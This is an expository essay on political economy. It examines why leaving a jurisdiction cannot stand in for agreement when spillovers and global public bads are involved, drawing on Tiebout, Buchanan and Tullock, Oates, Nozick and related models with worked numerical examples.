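# When leaving does not help: spillovers and global public bads as limits on exit as a substitute for agreement

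## What exit is meant to replace, and which goods allow it

In political economy, exit means leaving a jurisdiction, group or service instead of trying to change its rules. A jurisdiction is any territory or body with the power to make rules for those inside it. The alternative is voice, which means arguing, protesting or voting for different rules from within. The economist Albert Hirschman paired the two terms in 1970. Other theorists have since argued that people who disagree about how to live need not settle on one rule, because each can move to a community whose rules suit them. This proposal, called exit-based pluralism, grew out of work on federal states and local government. Some people now extend it to artificial intelligence and suggest that everyone choose an AI system with the values they like.

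The main objection to using exit in place of agreement is that a group's choices can affect people outside it who did not agree to them. These effects are called spillovers, or externalities. Suppose a town council votes that shops must close at six, then votes to let the local tannery empty its waste into a river from which other towns drink. A resident who hates early closing can move to a town where shops stay open later. The people downstream cannot escape the waste by leaving the town, because they never lived there, and they had no vote on the decision.

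### Why anyone wants a substitute for agreement

One way to protect people from bad collective decisions is to ask for everyone's consent, but groups seldom do. *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 book applying economic reasoning to constitutions, explains why by dividing the burden of living with other people's choices into two parts. External costs are what a person expects to suffer from the actions of others over whom they have no direct control. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, and they arise only when two or more people have to agree. Both costs are zero for very few activities, such as wearing red underwear, which harms nobody else and needs nobody else's agreement.

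In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock vary the number of people who must agree before the group acts. If any single resident of a town can order action in its name, everyone has their own street repaired at the general expense, and the town spends far too much on roads. As the required number rises, fewer decisions go against any given person. When a decision needs the consent of everyone it binds, a rule called unanimity, the expected external cost falls to zero because nobody willingly approves their own injury.

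Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise with the number of people who must agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity. While a coalition can still replace a greedy member, that member gains nothing by being stubborn. Once everyone must agree, each voter has a monopoly on something the others need, and can hold out for the whole gain from the deal. If *n* is the number who must agree, *C*(*n*) a person's expected external costs and *D*(*n*) their decision-making costs, then the best rule for that person and that activity is the *n* that minimizes *C*(*n*) + *D*(*n*). For most public business, that number is less than the whole group.

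If a town of 1,000 voters requires unanimity to set shop hours, one grocer can block a six o'clock closing rule until the others buy him off. If it requires only a majority, 501 voters can shut the shops of the other 499. Buchanan and Tullock insist that the harm to the 499 is a real external cost, because a tax that a person did not want is as external to them as soot from a neighbour's chimney.

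Laboratory evidence supports the basic trade-off. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had subjects play a bargaining game in which delay cost them money. Individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule, and the groups lost more to delay. In a further experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under either rule, and that unanimity was slower at both group sizes. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let groups choose their own voting rule. The groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were costly and external costs were low, and less restrictive rules brought higher profits. These experiments were games about money among strangers, and disputes over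 Sunday trading or abortion may be much harder to settle.

### How a right to leave lowers both costs

Suppose several towns provide the same services and a resident can move between them at a cost *m*. No decision can hurt that resident by more than *m*, because anyone facing a bigger loss will leave. Buchanan and Tullock add that *m* is also the most it is worth spending to persuade stubborn neighbours. If early closing would cost a grocer 30,000 over the years and moving costs 8,000, he can lose at most 8,000 and would sensibly spend no more than that on opposing the rule. Low moving costs therefore give residents some of the protection of a unanimity rule without giving anyone a veto.

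In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan took the idea further by assuming a Leviathan government that wants only to collect as much surplus revenue as it can. Freedom to trade and migrate, they wrote, "acts as a substitute for overt fiscal constraints". They likened its effect to that of demanding voting rules in the tradition of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted near-unanimous consent to taxes. In the limiting case, an idealised version of the economist Charles Tiebout's model of competing towns, even Leviathan has to supply what residents want at an efficient price. But this case requires costless moves, people with no attachment to any place, and public goods whose benefits stop at the border. If one territory has sunny beaches or oil, its government again has something to exploit, so Brennan and Buchanan expected a prudent citizen to want some written limit on taxation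 as well.

Buchanan (1996), in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, argued that a few people on the verge of leaving can restrain a government, which benefits neighbours who would never consider leaving. The legal scholar Ilya Somin considers moving a better political act than voting. Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, put the chance of casting the decisive vote in an American presidential election at roughly 1 in 60 million, whereas a person who chooses where to live usually gets what they chose. He quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's complaint that no collective rule except unanimity gives each participant real causal effect, and replies that moving comes fairly close.

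Somin acknowledges that leaving a job, relatives and friends is a greater burden than paying for a moving van. In response, he cites 2008 survey figures showing that 45 percent of Americans had moved between states at least once, and census data showing that households with incomes under $5,000 a year made such moves at twice the general rate. These figures are decent evidence that many people can move, but weaker evidence that they move to escape rules they dislike, since most give work as the reason. Somin points out, though, that policy affects where the jobs are. He also concedes that land cannot be moved.

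### Which goods allow it

The case for exit relies heavily on Brennan and Buchanan's assumption that benefits stop at the border, and whether that assumption holds depends on the good. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes private goods, which their owners can keep others from using, from public goods, which are there for all to consume and so may affect everyone. A "good" in this sense is any product or condition, welcome or not, though economists call it a "bad" when people broadly agree that they don't want it. Several intermediate cases fall between private goods such as a loaf of bread and public goods such as the climate.

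| Kind of good or effect | Can anyone keep others out? | How far it reaches | What leaving achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good (a loaf) | Yes, the owner | The buyer | The buyer tries another shop |
| Club good (a members' pool) | Yes, the members | The members | The member stops paying and stops swimming |
| Local public good (street lighting) | Not within the area | Everyone in the area, no one outside | The mover escapes both the service and the bill |
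| Spillover on neighbours (waste in a river) | No | People across the border | The town's critics escape its council; the waste still flows |
| Global public good or bad (the climate) | No | Everyone | The mover takes the same risk to a new address |

The shop-hours rule behaves like a local public good, or like a local public bad for people who like to shop late. Someone downstream on the river can escape the harm by moving to another valley, but they have to pay to avoid something other people chose. A global public bad is a harm or risk that reaches people everywhere and that no one can avoid by moving. This definition is stricter than that of Kaul and colleagues, who count harms that extend across countries, income groups and generations. They list financial meltdowns and computer hacking beside contagious disease, though a banking crisis can cross many borders and still leave some places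 nearly untouched.

Kaul and colleagues also stress that people often decide whether a good is public or private, and have changed their minds many times. If a firm downstream builds a treatment plant and pipes clean water to subscribers, safe drinking water becomes a club good, but the river stays just as polluted for the fish and for anyone who can't pay.

Not every spillover calls for a common rule. Buchanan and Tullock observe that the colour of a colleague's car affects the people who have to look at it, but that effect is too small to justify regulating car colours. For each activity, they compare the costs of leaving people alone, of a voluntary deal and of a collective rule, and favour whichever is lowest. Early closing may send some evening traffic to the next town, whose residents will probably put up with it.

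The best reply for a defender of exit in the river case is a voluntary deal. If bargaining were free, Buchanan and Tullock argue, private agreements would remove every spillover. The downstream towns would pay the tannery to stop, or the tannery would pay them to put up with the pollution, depending on who held the right to the water. This could well happen with one tannery and one town downstream. But a voluntary deal needs the consent of all, or nearly all, of those it affects, which Buchanan and Tullock note amounts to unanimity in practice. This is awkward for exit-based pluralism, because fully independent communities with no authority above them must deal with one another under the same rule whose holdouts made exit attractive.

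### A person moves, a region secedes, a firm relocates

Writers use "exit" for acts with quite different consequences. Most of the arguments above are based on the case of a resident moving house, where the person who escapes the rule is the one who was subject to it.

A region can also secede, leaving a state and taking its territory with it. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, show how a right to secede can make unanimous agreement possible. In their model, two regions produce more together than apart, and whichever holds the majority in each period proposes how to divide the product. The minority can accept the proposal or cause a costly deadlock.

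Suppose each region produces 10 alone, the two together produce 24, and deadlock leaves each with 7. The region with the majority then offers the other 7 and keeps 17. A weak region that holds the majority one year in five averages 9, which is less than it had alone, so it refuses to join. If it can secede at a cost of 1, and values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, the stronger region has to raise its offer to about 8.3. The weak region's average then rises just above 10, and both regions agree to join.

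The result depends on leaving being easy and on one side being much weaker. Many constitutional scholars fear the opposite effect. Leventoglu and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that a right to secede would invite blackmail and strategic behaviour, and they count only four national constitutions that explicitly provide for one: those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Secession can also turn an internal problem into a spillover. If the tannery's district leaves the regional authority that polices the river, its waste will cross a new border.

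A third sort of exit is a firm relocating to escape a rule. Theorists mainly offer the first two sorts, exit by persons and by regions, as substitutes for consent, though Buchanan also counts the power to shift investment and trade across borders among the checks on political exploitation. That power does check a greedy government, but it works equally well against one that is merely careful. A tannery facing a strict waste rule can move upstream to a laxer town, and its departure doesn't show whether the people who drink the water agree.

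Economists call the feared result a race to the bottom, in which governments cut protections to attract business. Somin thinks critics exaggerate it. He relies on the legal scholar Richard Revesz, who argued that clean surroundings also attract prosperous taxpayers, and he notes that American states pioneered many environmental protections before the federal government required them. This is a good reply for pollution that stays where it is produced, because a town that fouls its own wells drives residents away. It is much weaker when the river carries the pollution to a neighbouring town, because the polluting town then keeps both the jobs and its own clean water.

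### The objection, step by step

1. A right to leave can stand in for a person's consent to a decision only if leaving would spare that person the harm.
2. Some choices made inside one group harm people outside it.
3. For some of these harms, moving neither protects the person who moves nor reduces the total.
4. Separate groups, each free to set its own rules, will not curb such harms sufficiently unprompted.
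5. For those harms, then, exit cannot replace agreement, and the groups need some rule that binds them all.

The first premise is about what consent means, so measurement can't settle it. Evidence can test the next three. Depending on the harm, chemists, epidemiologists or accountants can determine whether it crosses a border. Testing whether moving helps requires measuring both the safety of those who move and the river's pollution, because a family that leaves the valley may be safer even though the river is no cleaner. Enough departures might also frighten the town into changing its policy, and the third premise would then fail for that harm.

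The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Groups can free ride, meaning they benefit from what others spend or give up without contributing themselves, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. In a weakest-link risk, the least careful actor determines the danger for everybody, so restraint by all the others may achieve nothing. But neighbours sometimes strike bargains, and a group may clean up for reasons of its own. The shop-hours rule does not meet the second premise to any serious degree. The river meets the second premise and part of the third, and whether it meets the fourth depends on the facts of the case.

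Somin is one of the strongest advocates of exit, but for emissions and financial crises he recommends a treaty. In *A Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* (2017), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, he grants for the sake of argument that some problems are too big for any one nation. He proposes an agreement among a few major powers, each so large that its own defection would wreck the arrangement and leave nothing to free ride on. He opposes a world government because people would have nowhere to flee if it turned despotic. He imagines one with a 1 percent chance of collapsing into dictatorship each year and puts the risk over a century at 37 percent. That is actually the chance that it survives; the risk is about 63 percent, which helps his case.

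## Economic models of when moving works

Economists have tried to specify the conditions under which moving can substitute for agreement. They usually start from the model of competing towns that Brennan and Buchanan borrowed for their Leviathan government. Tiebout (1956) devised it in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* to answer Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who had argued that a government could not learn from any market how much of a public good people want. Because voters can free ride, they argued, a rational voter will understate their interest in the good and hope to avoid the tax.

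Tiebout accepted this argument for national spending but not for local spending. A family leaving the city can choose among suburbs whose taxes and services are already largely set. If it moves to one with expensive schools, it reveals that it wants them and also pays for them through its taxes.

### Tiebout's towns

The model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People move freely to whichever community suits them best.
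2. They know what each community taxes and provides.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. One community's public services have no good or bad effects on another community.
6. Each set of services has a best size of community, at which the cost per resident is lowest.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, and those above it try to shed them.

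Tiebout used a beach to illustrate a town's best size. Suppose the residents' tastes call for 500 yards of beach for 13,000 people. If the beach is only 600 yards long, the town can't double its population and still meet those tastes, so latecomers have to find a similar town or settle for something else.

Under these assumptions, departures carry useful information. If lifeguards everywhere won higher wages, taxes would rise in seaside towns, and people who seldom swim would consider moving inland. If enough of them moved, the country would employ fewer lifeguards, just as people in an ordinary market buy less of something when its price rises.

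Tiebout also considered a more extreme version with infinitely many communities, in which everyone finds a perfect match, if necessary in a town with a population of one. He thought this solution trite, since it amounts to "making each person his own municipal government". But it shows how much depends on the fifth assumption, that towns don't affect each other. If each town has one resident, this means assuming that people don't affect each other. The more finely people sort themselves, the more of what they do affects people outside their own borders, as would happen if the tannery's district seceded.

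Tiebout knew that real towns break the fifth assumption. He wrote that his own community gained when its neighbour sprayed trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffered when its neighbour had inadequate law enforcement. Where such effects are important enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", giving the sheriff, the state police and the FBI as examples. He added that communities with similar tastes often lie side by side, as in the rich suburbs of Westchester, and that this limits the damage. That is probably true if both suburbs want healthy elms, though each may still be tempted to leave the spraying to the other.

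However, he set a demanding test for merging towns. He argued that economic reasoning alone supports a merger only if residents get more of some service for the same total cost and no less of any other. Advocates of a single police force for metropolitan Chicago couldn't prove their case by that standard, since one community might end up with less protection. The test comes close to a unanimity rule. A merger that stopped the tannery would fail the test if the tannery's own town lost anything, unless the towns downstream paid compensation.

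Even without spillovers, free movement may not sort people as well as Tiebout hoped. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, review models in which people move freely and each town decides by majority vote. In some of these models, people end up in mixed communities of the wrong size. To get the efficient result, theorists had to add competing developers who build whole communities and charge an entry fee. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a useful benchmark but generally unrealistic. The evidence on sorting is also mixed. They cite a study by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, who found that communities had grown more alike over time, when sorting should have made them more different. Another study, by Randall Eberts and Timothy Gronberg, found that incomes vary less within school districts in metropolitan areas that have more districts.

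### How large the deciding group should be

Buchanan and Tullock asked how many people a government should cover, and answered by comparing the same two costs they used to choose a voting rule. The deciding group should expand as long as spillovers from jurisdictions outside it cost more than the extra decision-making needed to include those jurisdictions.

Buchanan and Tullock's example is elementary education. A family's schooling decisions affect its own members most, followed by the local community, the wider municipality and the state. A family in Portland, Oregon, even has a remote effect on one in North Carolina. Buchanan and Tullock give no figures, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose bad schooling decisions by the neighbours would cost a family 100 a year, those in the rest of the city another 30, and those in the rest of the state another 5. Bringing these groups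 into a common decision would cost the family 20, 25 and 40 respectively in meetings, campaigns and delay. The deciding group should then include the neighbourhood and the rest of the city but not the rest of the state, and the family should accept the remaining cost of 5.

The rule applies to each activity separately, so a valley could have one authority for its river and a dozen for shop hours.

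Buchanan and Tullock treat small units as the default. A majority is easier to assemble among 100 voters than among 1,000, and a right to leave protects people better when they have many small units to choose from. They conclude that only "the overwhelming importance of the externality" that remains after local action can justify large units.

"Overwhelming" is a stricter standard than the rule, which requires only that one cost exceed the other. The stricter standard seems to come from the value of letting people leave, which is a fair consideration for schools and shop hours. But when nobody can escape a harm by moving, a common decision about it does not take away any protection people had.

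The rule also implies that people who disagree deeply should do less collectively. Buchanan and Tullock expect such people to bargain longer, because they know less about one another's tastes, and to have more to fear from being outvoted, so both costs of collective action are high. They suggest that many activities Sweden could reasonably organize through the state should stay private in India, Switzerland or the United States. But disagreement does not reduce a spillover such as river pollution, so leaving the matter private may simply let the pollution continue.

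### Two regions and a common government

Wallace Oates gave this trade-off its best-known form in 1972. His decentralization theorem assumes that a good's benefits stay inside each jurisdiction and that a central government can't supply the good more cheaply than local ones can. Total welfare is then at least as high when each jurisdiction provides the efficient amount for its own residents as when all jurisdictions get the same amount. Local choice has no disadvantage under these assumptions because there are no spillovers to neglect and no savings from scale to lose.

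Once there are spillovers, the comparison can go either way. Suppose two regions value a unit of mosquito control at 4 and 2, and a share *k* of what each region provides also benefits the other. A region that values the good at *v*, provides *g* and has a neighbour that provides *h* receives

*v*(*g* + *kh*) − *g*²/2,

where the last term is the cost of its own provision.

If the regions choose separately, each ignores the mosquitoes it kills next door and keeps spending until another unit costs as much as its own residents think it is worth. They therefore provide 4 and 2 units. Their payoffs are 8 + 8*k* and 2 + 8*k*, for a total of 10 + 16*k*.

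If a common government gives both regions the same level *g*, their combined payoff is 6(1 + *k*)*g* − *g*². This is highest at *g* = 3(1 + *k*), where it equals 9(1 + *k*)². With no spillover, the combined payoff is 9 under the common government and 10 under separate choice, because the common level is too low for one region and too high for the other. As *k* rises, the benefits to the neighboring region that separate choice ignores come to outweigh the loss from giving both regions the same level. Common provision gives the higher payoff when 9*k*² + 2*k* − 1 is positive, which happens when *k* exceeds about 0.24.

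Oates's reason why a common government has to treat both regions alike, quoted in Koethenbuerger (2007), *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, is that local governments know more about local tastes and costs than a central agency is likely to. A fully informed and impartial planner could give each region a different level and achieve 10 + 16*k* + 10*k*², which is never worse than separate choice. Oates also proposed a less intrusive remedy, as Agrawal and colleagues explain. The central government pays each region a matching grant for what it provides, at a rate that depends on how much of the benefit spills over. In the example, a grant equal to the neighbour's benefit from each unit would lead the regions to choose the planner's levels themselves, but they would still need a common authority to collect the money for the grants.

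Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate questioned the assumption of an impartial planner in 2003. In their model, voters in each region elect a representative to a central legislature, which can spend different amounts in different places but taxes everyone alike. If the legislature works by narrow majorities, whoever is in power favours their own region. In the mosquito example with no spillover, if the region that values control at 4 is in power, it gives itself 8 units, because its neighbour pays half the bill, and gives the neighbour none. The benefit and the cost are both 32, so the total net benefit is zero.

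Compromise among legislators doesn't entirely solve the problem, because voters anticipate it. In the same example, each region would elect someone who valued mosquito control twice as much as its voters did, to get more of it at shared expense. The regions would end up with 8 and 4 units, and total welfare would again be zero.

The table compares total welfare in the two-region example under four arrangements.

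| Share *k* that reaches the neighbour | Each region chooses for itself | Impartial planner, same level for both | Impartial planner, different levels | Region in power chooses, both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 26 | 36 | 36 | 32 |

When the region in power decides, total welfare is 32*k*, and common government beats separate choice only if *k* exceeds 0.625. Without partisan politics, the threshold would be about a quarter. Even two regions with identical tastes, each valuing the good at 3, would do better apart until *k* reached 0.5, whereas with Oates's planner any spillover would favour joining. Strong spillovers still favour the common government, partly because they reduce the conflict between the regions, since a ruling region that benefits from its neighbour's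 mosquito control will pay for some of it.

Koethenbuerger points out that requiring both regions to get the same amount can raise welfare by reducing the incentive for pork-barrel spending. If the region in power had to choose one level for both, it would pick the level that suited itself, and total welfare would be 8(1 + *k*)². This is higher than under separate choice once *k* exceeds 0.5. Uniformity is a weakness of common government in Oates's account, but here it also protects the minority from the majority.

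Koethenbuerger's own result is that, over some range, growing spillovers weaken the case for a common government, although one would expect them to strengthen it. Suppose two regions value a good at 2 and 7, and the benefit from it grows with the square root of the amount. With no spillover, the regions spend 53 in total when they choose separately, against 40.5 under a uniform central policy, because the region that values the good more spends so heavily. Total welfare is 12.5 higher under separate choice. If 5 percent of each region's provision now reaches the other, the difference grows to about 13, because the regions provide more when they choose separately and so more spills over.

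This effect appears only where spillovers are small and separate choice is already better. Koethenbuerger also shows that, in his model, as spillovers grow, welfare under common provision overtakes welfare under separate choice at most once and then stays ahead. These results give some support to local choice when spillovers are mild, but none when harms reach everyone in full.

### When people leave the community that acts

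The models so far compare ways of governing people who stay where they are. Letting them move can make a global harm worse.

In a hypothetical example, 100 jurisdictions of equal size can each make one cut in a harm that reaches them all. A cut costs the jurisdiction that makes it 9.8 and is worth 0.5 to every jurisdiction, including that one. A jurisdiction that acts alone loses 9.3. If all 100 act, each receives 50 and pays 9.8, so each gains 40.2. But whatever the others do, each jurisdiction is 9.3 better off if it doesn't act.

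If residents can move, those in the one jurisdiction that acts have a reason to leave. They pay 9.8 between them and face the same harm as everyone else, while anyone who leaves keeps the benefit of the cut and avoids its cost. If a fifth of the taxpayers leave and the bill stays the same, each of those who remain owes a quarter more, which gives more of them a reason to follow. If 99 jurisdictions act and one does not, people have just as strong an incentive to move to the one that free rides.

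In Tiebout's example, non-swimmers leave seaside towns because they don't want lifeguards, so the towns can learn from their departure what they want. People who leave a place that is cutting global pollution may want the cut very much. Their departure shows only that they would rather have it at someone else's expense, and a government would be wrong to infer that they oppose the policy.

The problem arises partly because the jurisdictions are small. If the 100 jurisdictions merged into five blocs of 20, each cut would return 10 to the bloc that paid 9.8 for it, so every bloc would have a reason to act without waiting for the other four. Twenty separate jurisdictions could get the same result by treaty if they could stop members from dropping out, a problem that game theory studies. Both solutions enlarge the group that decides, as Buchanan and Tullock's rule would suggest, while Tiebout's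 model works better with more and smaller communities.

Hoel and Shapiro (2001), in *Population Mobility and Transboundary Environmental Problems*, make a serious argument that moving can help even when there are spillovers. They assume that everyone is identical and can move at no cost, so people keep moving until life is equally good everywhere. Since no government can make its own residents better off than anyone else's, every government does best for them by raising the welfare that all regions share. If all the other regions follow the best set of policies, a region cannot gain by departing from it. This holds for almost any kind of spillover.

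In the 100-jurisdiction example, perfect mobility of this kind would spread the cost of a single cut across all jurisdictions, so each would bear about 0.1 and gain 0.5. This requires departures to help the people who stay, perhaps by raising wages or lowering rents. In the earlier version, departures hurt the people who stayed because fewer taxpayers shared a fixed bill.

In Hoel and Shapiro's model, the best outcome is stable once the regions reach it, but worse outcomes can be stable too. In one of their examples, two regions shelter behind the same dike, which is only as good as its worse-kept section. With their figures, good maintenance gives each region a welfare of 0.5. Both can also be stuck at zero, because a region that repairs its section while the other does not bears the cost and is no safer. This is a weakest-link risk, so the regions need to coordinate even though they want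 the same thing. Hoel and Shapiro also say that their model is unsuitable for climate change and the ozone layer, since people can't move freely between all the countries involved.

Hoel and Shapiro's later paper, *Transboundary Environmental Problems with Mobile but Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), weakens the argument further. When people differ from one another, uncoordinated policies are generally inefficient. In one example, the outcome is efficient when nobody can move but inefficient when people can. Exit-based pluralism exists because people want different things, so a result that depends on everyone being the same gives it little support.

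Agrawal and colleagues describe a related model by Dietmar Wellisch, in which communities make voluntary payments to one another to prevent unwanted migration. The payments also lead communities to take account of spillovers, without intervention by a central government. This is closer to bargaining between communities than to each community acting independently.

### An argument that separate policies are enough

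The most direct challenge to the claim that separate groups won't curb shared harms is *Think Locally, Act Locally* (Ogawa and Wildasin 2007), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2009. Ogawa and Wildasin use a model about factories to argue that governments can reach an efficient result without any treaty, bargain or higher authority, even though each government cares only about its own residents and knows nothing of the damage elsewhere.

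Residents do not move, but capital moves to wherever it earns the most after tax. Each unit of capital, such as a factory, causes damage *a* where it operates and a fraction β of that damage in every other jurisdiction. The total amount of capital is fixed, and each government chooses its own tax on the capital within its borders.

Suppose *a* is 1 and β is 0.6, and a unit of damage costs the residents of one port 10 and those of another port 4. If the first port drives a factory away, its local damage falls by 1, but 0.6 comes back from wherever the factory reopens. Ogawa and Wildasin call this a spillback. The port gains only 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it sets its tax at 4. The second port likewise sets its tax at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

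Because of the difference in tax, investors will keep a factory in the first port only if it produces 2.4 more there than in the second. This is the right threshold because moving a factory from the first port to the second reduces damage in the first by 4 and increases it in the second by 1.6, a net reduction of 2.4. Everyone else suffers 0.6 of the damage wherever the factory stands. Although each government has considered only its own interest, the factories end up where a benevolent planner would have put them.

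The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a fixed amount of pollution is distributed efficiently. For greenhouse gases, β equals 1, so the damage everywhere depends only on the world's total capital, which no government in the model can change. The taxes meant to limit damage fall to zero, and this is efficient in the model because moving factories would help no one. The 100 jurisdictions in the earlier example, by contrast, could choose whether to reduce total pollution.

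Under Ogawa and Wildasin's proposal for pollution permits, a national authority decides how much pollution to allow, and local governments tax or subsidize the permits to influence where it occurs. Local choice is valuable here because residents of different places can act on different views about clean air, but the authority still has to choose the total for everyone.

The result also requires every unit of capital to do the same damage and to send the same fraction of it everywhere else. A river breaks both conditions, because a tannery near the source harms every town below it while one at the mouth harms almost none. Ogawa and Wildasin acknowledge that their proof fails when spillovers differ between places, but reply that the loss will be modest if the differences are modest. The case for a common authority therefore has to rest on those differences, not just on the existence of spillovers.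 If the total is fixed or someone has already settled it, the result shows that not every spillover calls for central control.

Fell and Kaffine (2013), in *Think locally, act locally*, observe that the result, taken to its extreme, would make agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol irrelevant. Several economists have responded by letting total pollution change in the model. Fell and Kaffine (2014), in *Can decentralized planning really achieve first-best in the presence of environmental spillovers?*, let owners retire capital and governments pay to clean up pollution. The policies that governments choose separately then generally differ from those a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose.

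In *Interjurisdictional Spillovers, Decentralized Policymaking and the Elasticity of Capital Supply*, Eichner and Runkel (2010) assume that people save less when the return on saving falls. A tax on capital in one jurisdiction therefore slightly reduces the total capital stock, which lowers pollution for everyone. The government that sets the tax ignores the benefit to other jurisdictions, so taxes are too low wherever pollution crosses borders.

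How much this matters depends on how strongly saving responds to its return, and estimates vary. Eichner and Runkel cite a range from almost zero to 0.4 for the percentage rise in saving that follows a 1 percent rise in the return, along with some estimates well above 1. If the figure is near zero, this objection does not undermine Ogawa and Wildasin's conclusion. Otherwise, the distortion tends to worsen as the number of jurisdictions grows, which is a problem for arguments that rely on Tiebout's third assumption, that there are many communities to choose from.

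In *Transboundary Pollution, Tax Competition, and the Efficiency of Uncoordinated Environmental Regulation*, Yamagishi (2018) keeps the amount of capital fixed but lets each government decide how much pollution a factory may emit. Stricter standards cost firms money and drive capital away, while part of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Governments therefore set standards that are too loose, and Yamagishi concludes that they need an international agreement. However, he finds that regulation may become too strict if the voter whose opinion decides policy owns more capital than average, and that it can be efficient if that voter owns none.

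Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Ogawa and Wildasin's result, like Wellisch's, is perhaps an "idiosyncratic" exception to the general view that spillovers lead to inefficiency. That seems reasonable for harms whose total can change. Where the total has already been fixed, competition between jurisdictions may distribute factories reasonably well.

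## Philosophical accounts of a world of freely chosen communities

In Tiebout's model, a family that leaves a town stops using its services and paying for them at the same time. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman treated the members of an organisation as both producers and consumers of what it does. Someone who leaves a party, a ministry or a country that is doing damage stops contributing to the damage but may still be affected by it. Hirschman called this kind of damage a public evil.

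### Leaving and still living with the result

Hirschman wanted to explain why people stay in organisations that they think are going wrong. He argued that staying can make sense when a person's departure would make the organisation worse and the person would still care how it performs after leaving. Neither condition holds for a shopper who changes brands of toothpaste, since losing one customer barely affects the manufacturer and the shopper no longer cares about the old brand.

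Parents who move a child from a bad state school to a private one may meet both conditions. The state school loses the sort of parents who complain effectively, and the family still lives among neighbours, employees and voters whom the school has taught. Labaree (2021), in *No Exit*, argues that people can leave education as a private good but not as a public one. He also argues that state schools, as political institutions, respond to people who stay and fight rather than to customers who leave. If he is right, a school board would learn very little from the kind of departures that guide Tiebout's towns.

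When people can't escape the results of a decision by leaving, leaving serves a different purpose. A minister who resigns over a war will still live in a country at war, and she resigns because she hopes to oppose it better from outside the government. She is choosing between using her voice inside the government and using it outside. Exit was supposed to spare people such arguments, but the minister has to keep arguing after she resigns.

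A member of an organisation that produces a public evil can have more reason to stay as the evil gets worse, because if she believes that she restrains the organisation, she has more harm to prevent. With an ordinary product, worse quality gives customers more reason to leave. Suppose a member of the tannery town's council thinks that her vote and her nagging lower the chance of a dangerous spill by 5 percentage points. If a spill would do damage of 1,000, her staying is worth 50. If it would do damage of 100,000, her staying is worth 5,000, and she will find it much harder to justify resigning on the grounds that she dislikes her colleagues.

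People who like being in office can use the same reasoning as an excuse to stay. But the reasoning can also favour resigning. If the councillor could lower the chance of a spill by 8 percentage points by resigning and campaigning from the next valley, a bigger danger would be a stronger reason to resign. What she should do depends on where she would be more effective, and a bigger danger only increases the harm a wrong choice would do.

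For a harm as widespread as climate change, a single household's departure usually fails Hirschman's first condition because it doesn't make the pollution worse. Hirschman thought Americans were unusually inclined to solve their problems by "physical flight" because they had a vast country and easy transport. He suspected that this helped to explain their conformism, since people who can leave their neighbours have less reason to quarrel with them. But he classed these flights as "exits from private rather than public goods".

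### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for a world of freely chosen communities in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world to live in, with any inhabitants you like. Each of them can leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants have the same right. You can't make yourself a tyrant, because your subjects would all prefer an identical world without you. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting one that they would rather join.

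Nozick argues that these worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person would receive roughly what their presence is worth to the others. He calls the argument intuitive and admits that he hasn't shown that any stable world exists. For instance, if a community of *n* people had a total income of *n*², each member's share would be *n*, and everyone would keep leaving for larger communities.

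The nearest thing in real life is a wide range of communities that people can join if admitted and leave if they wish. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. He doubts that one kind of society could suit Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and thinks that even if one could, nobody would discover it by planning. People have to try communities out and abandon the bad ones. A community within the framework may restrict books and sexual conduct, or refuse to let members opt out of sharing their income equally, as a small communist settlement might.

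Nozick lists the ways the real world differs from his model, and one of them violates Tiebout's fifth assumption. In the model, an association affects another only by drawing away some of its members. Real communities "impinge upon one another", so they need a way to settle disputes. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which also prevents communities from seizing one another's people or property and enforces each person's right to leave. He equates the framework with a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. He doesn't specify how the authority should resolve conflicts between communities, except that it should do so in some reasonable fashion.

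Nozick says more about spillovers in his fourth chapter, on risk and pollution. Risk is a problem for his theory because the theory treats rights as a boundary around each person, and it is hard to say how small a chance of crossing that boundary still violates it. Suppose each factory on a river adds 1 in 100,000 to a drinker's chance of dying. One factory would frighten nobody, but a thousand would raise the chance by about 1 in 100. Banning them all would be too strict, since the drinkers could tolerate a hundred. Somebody therefore has to decide which hundred may stay, or tax the factories until the others close. Nozick concedes that this would take "a central or unified" apparatus, which people living without a state would not have. He hopes some process might produce the right total without anyone planning it, but acknowledges that nobody has described one.

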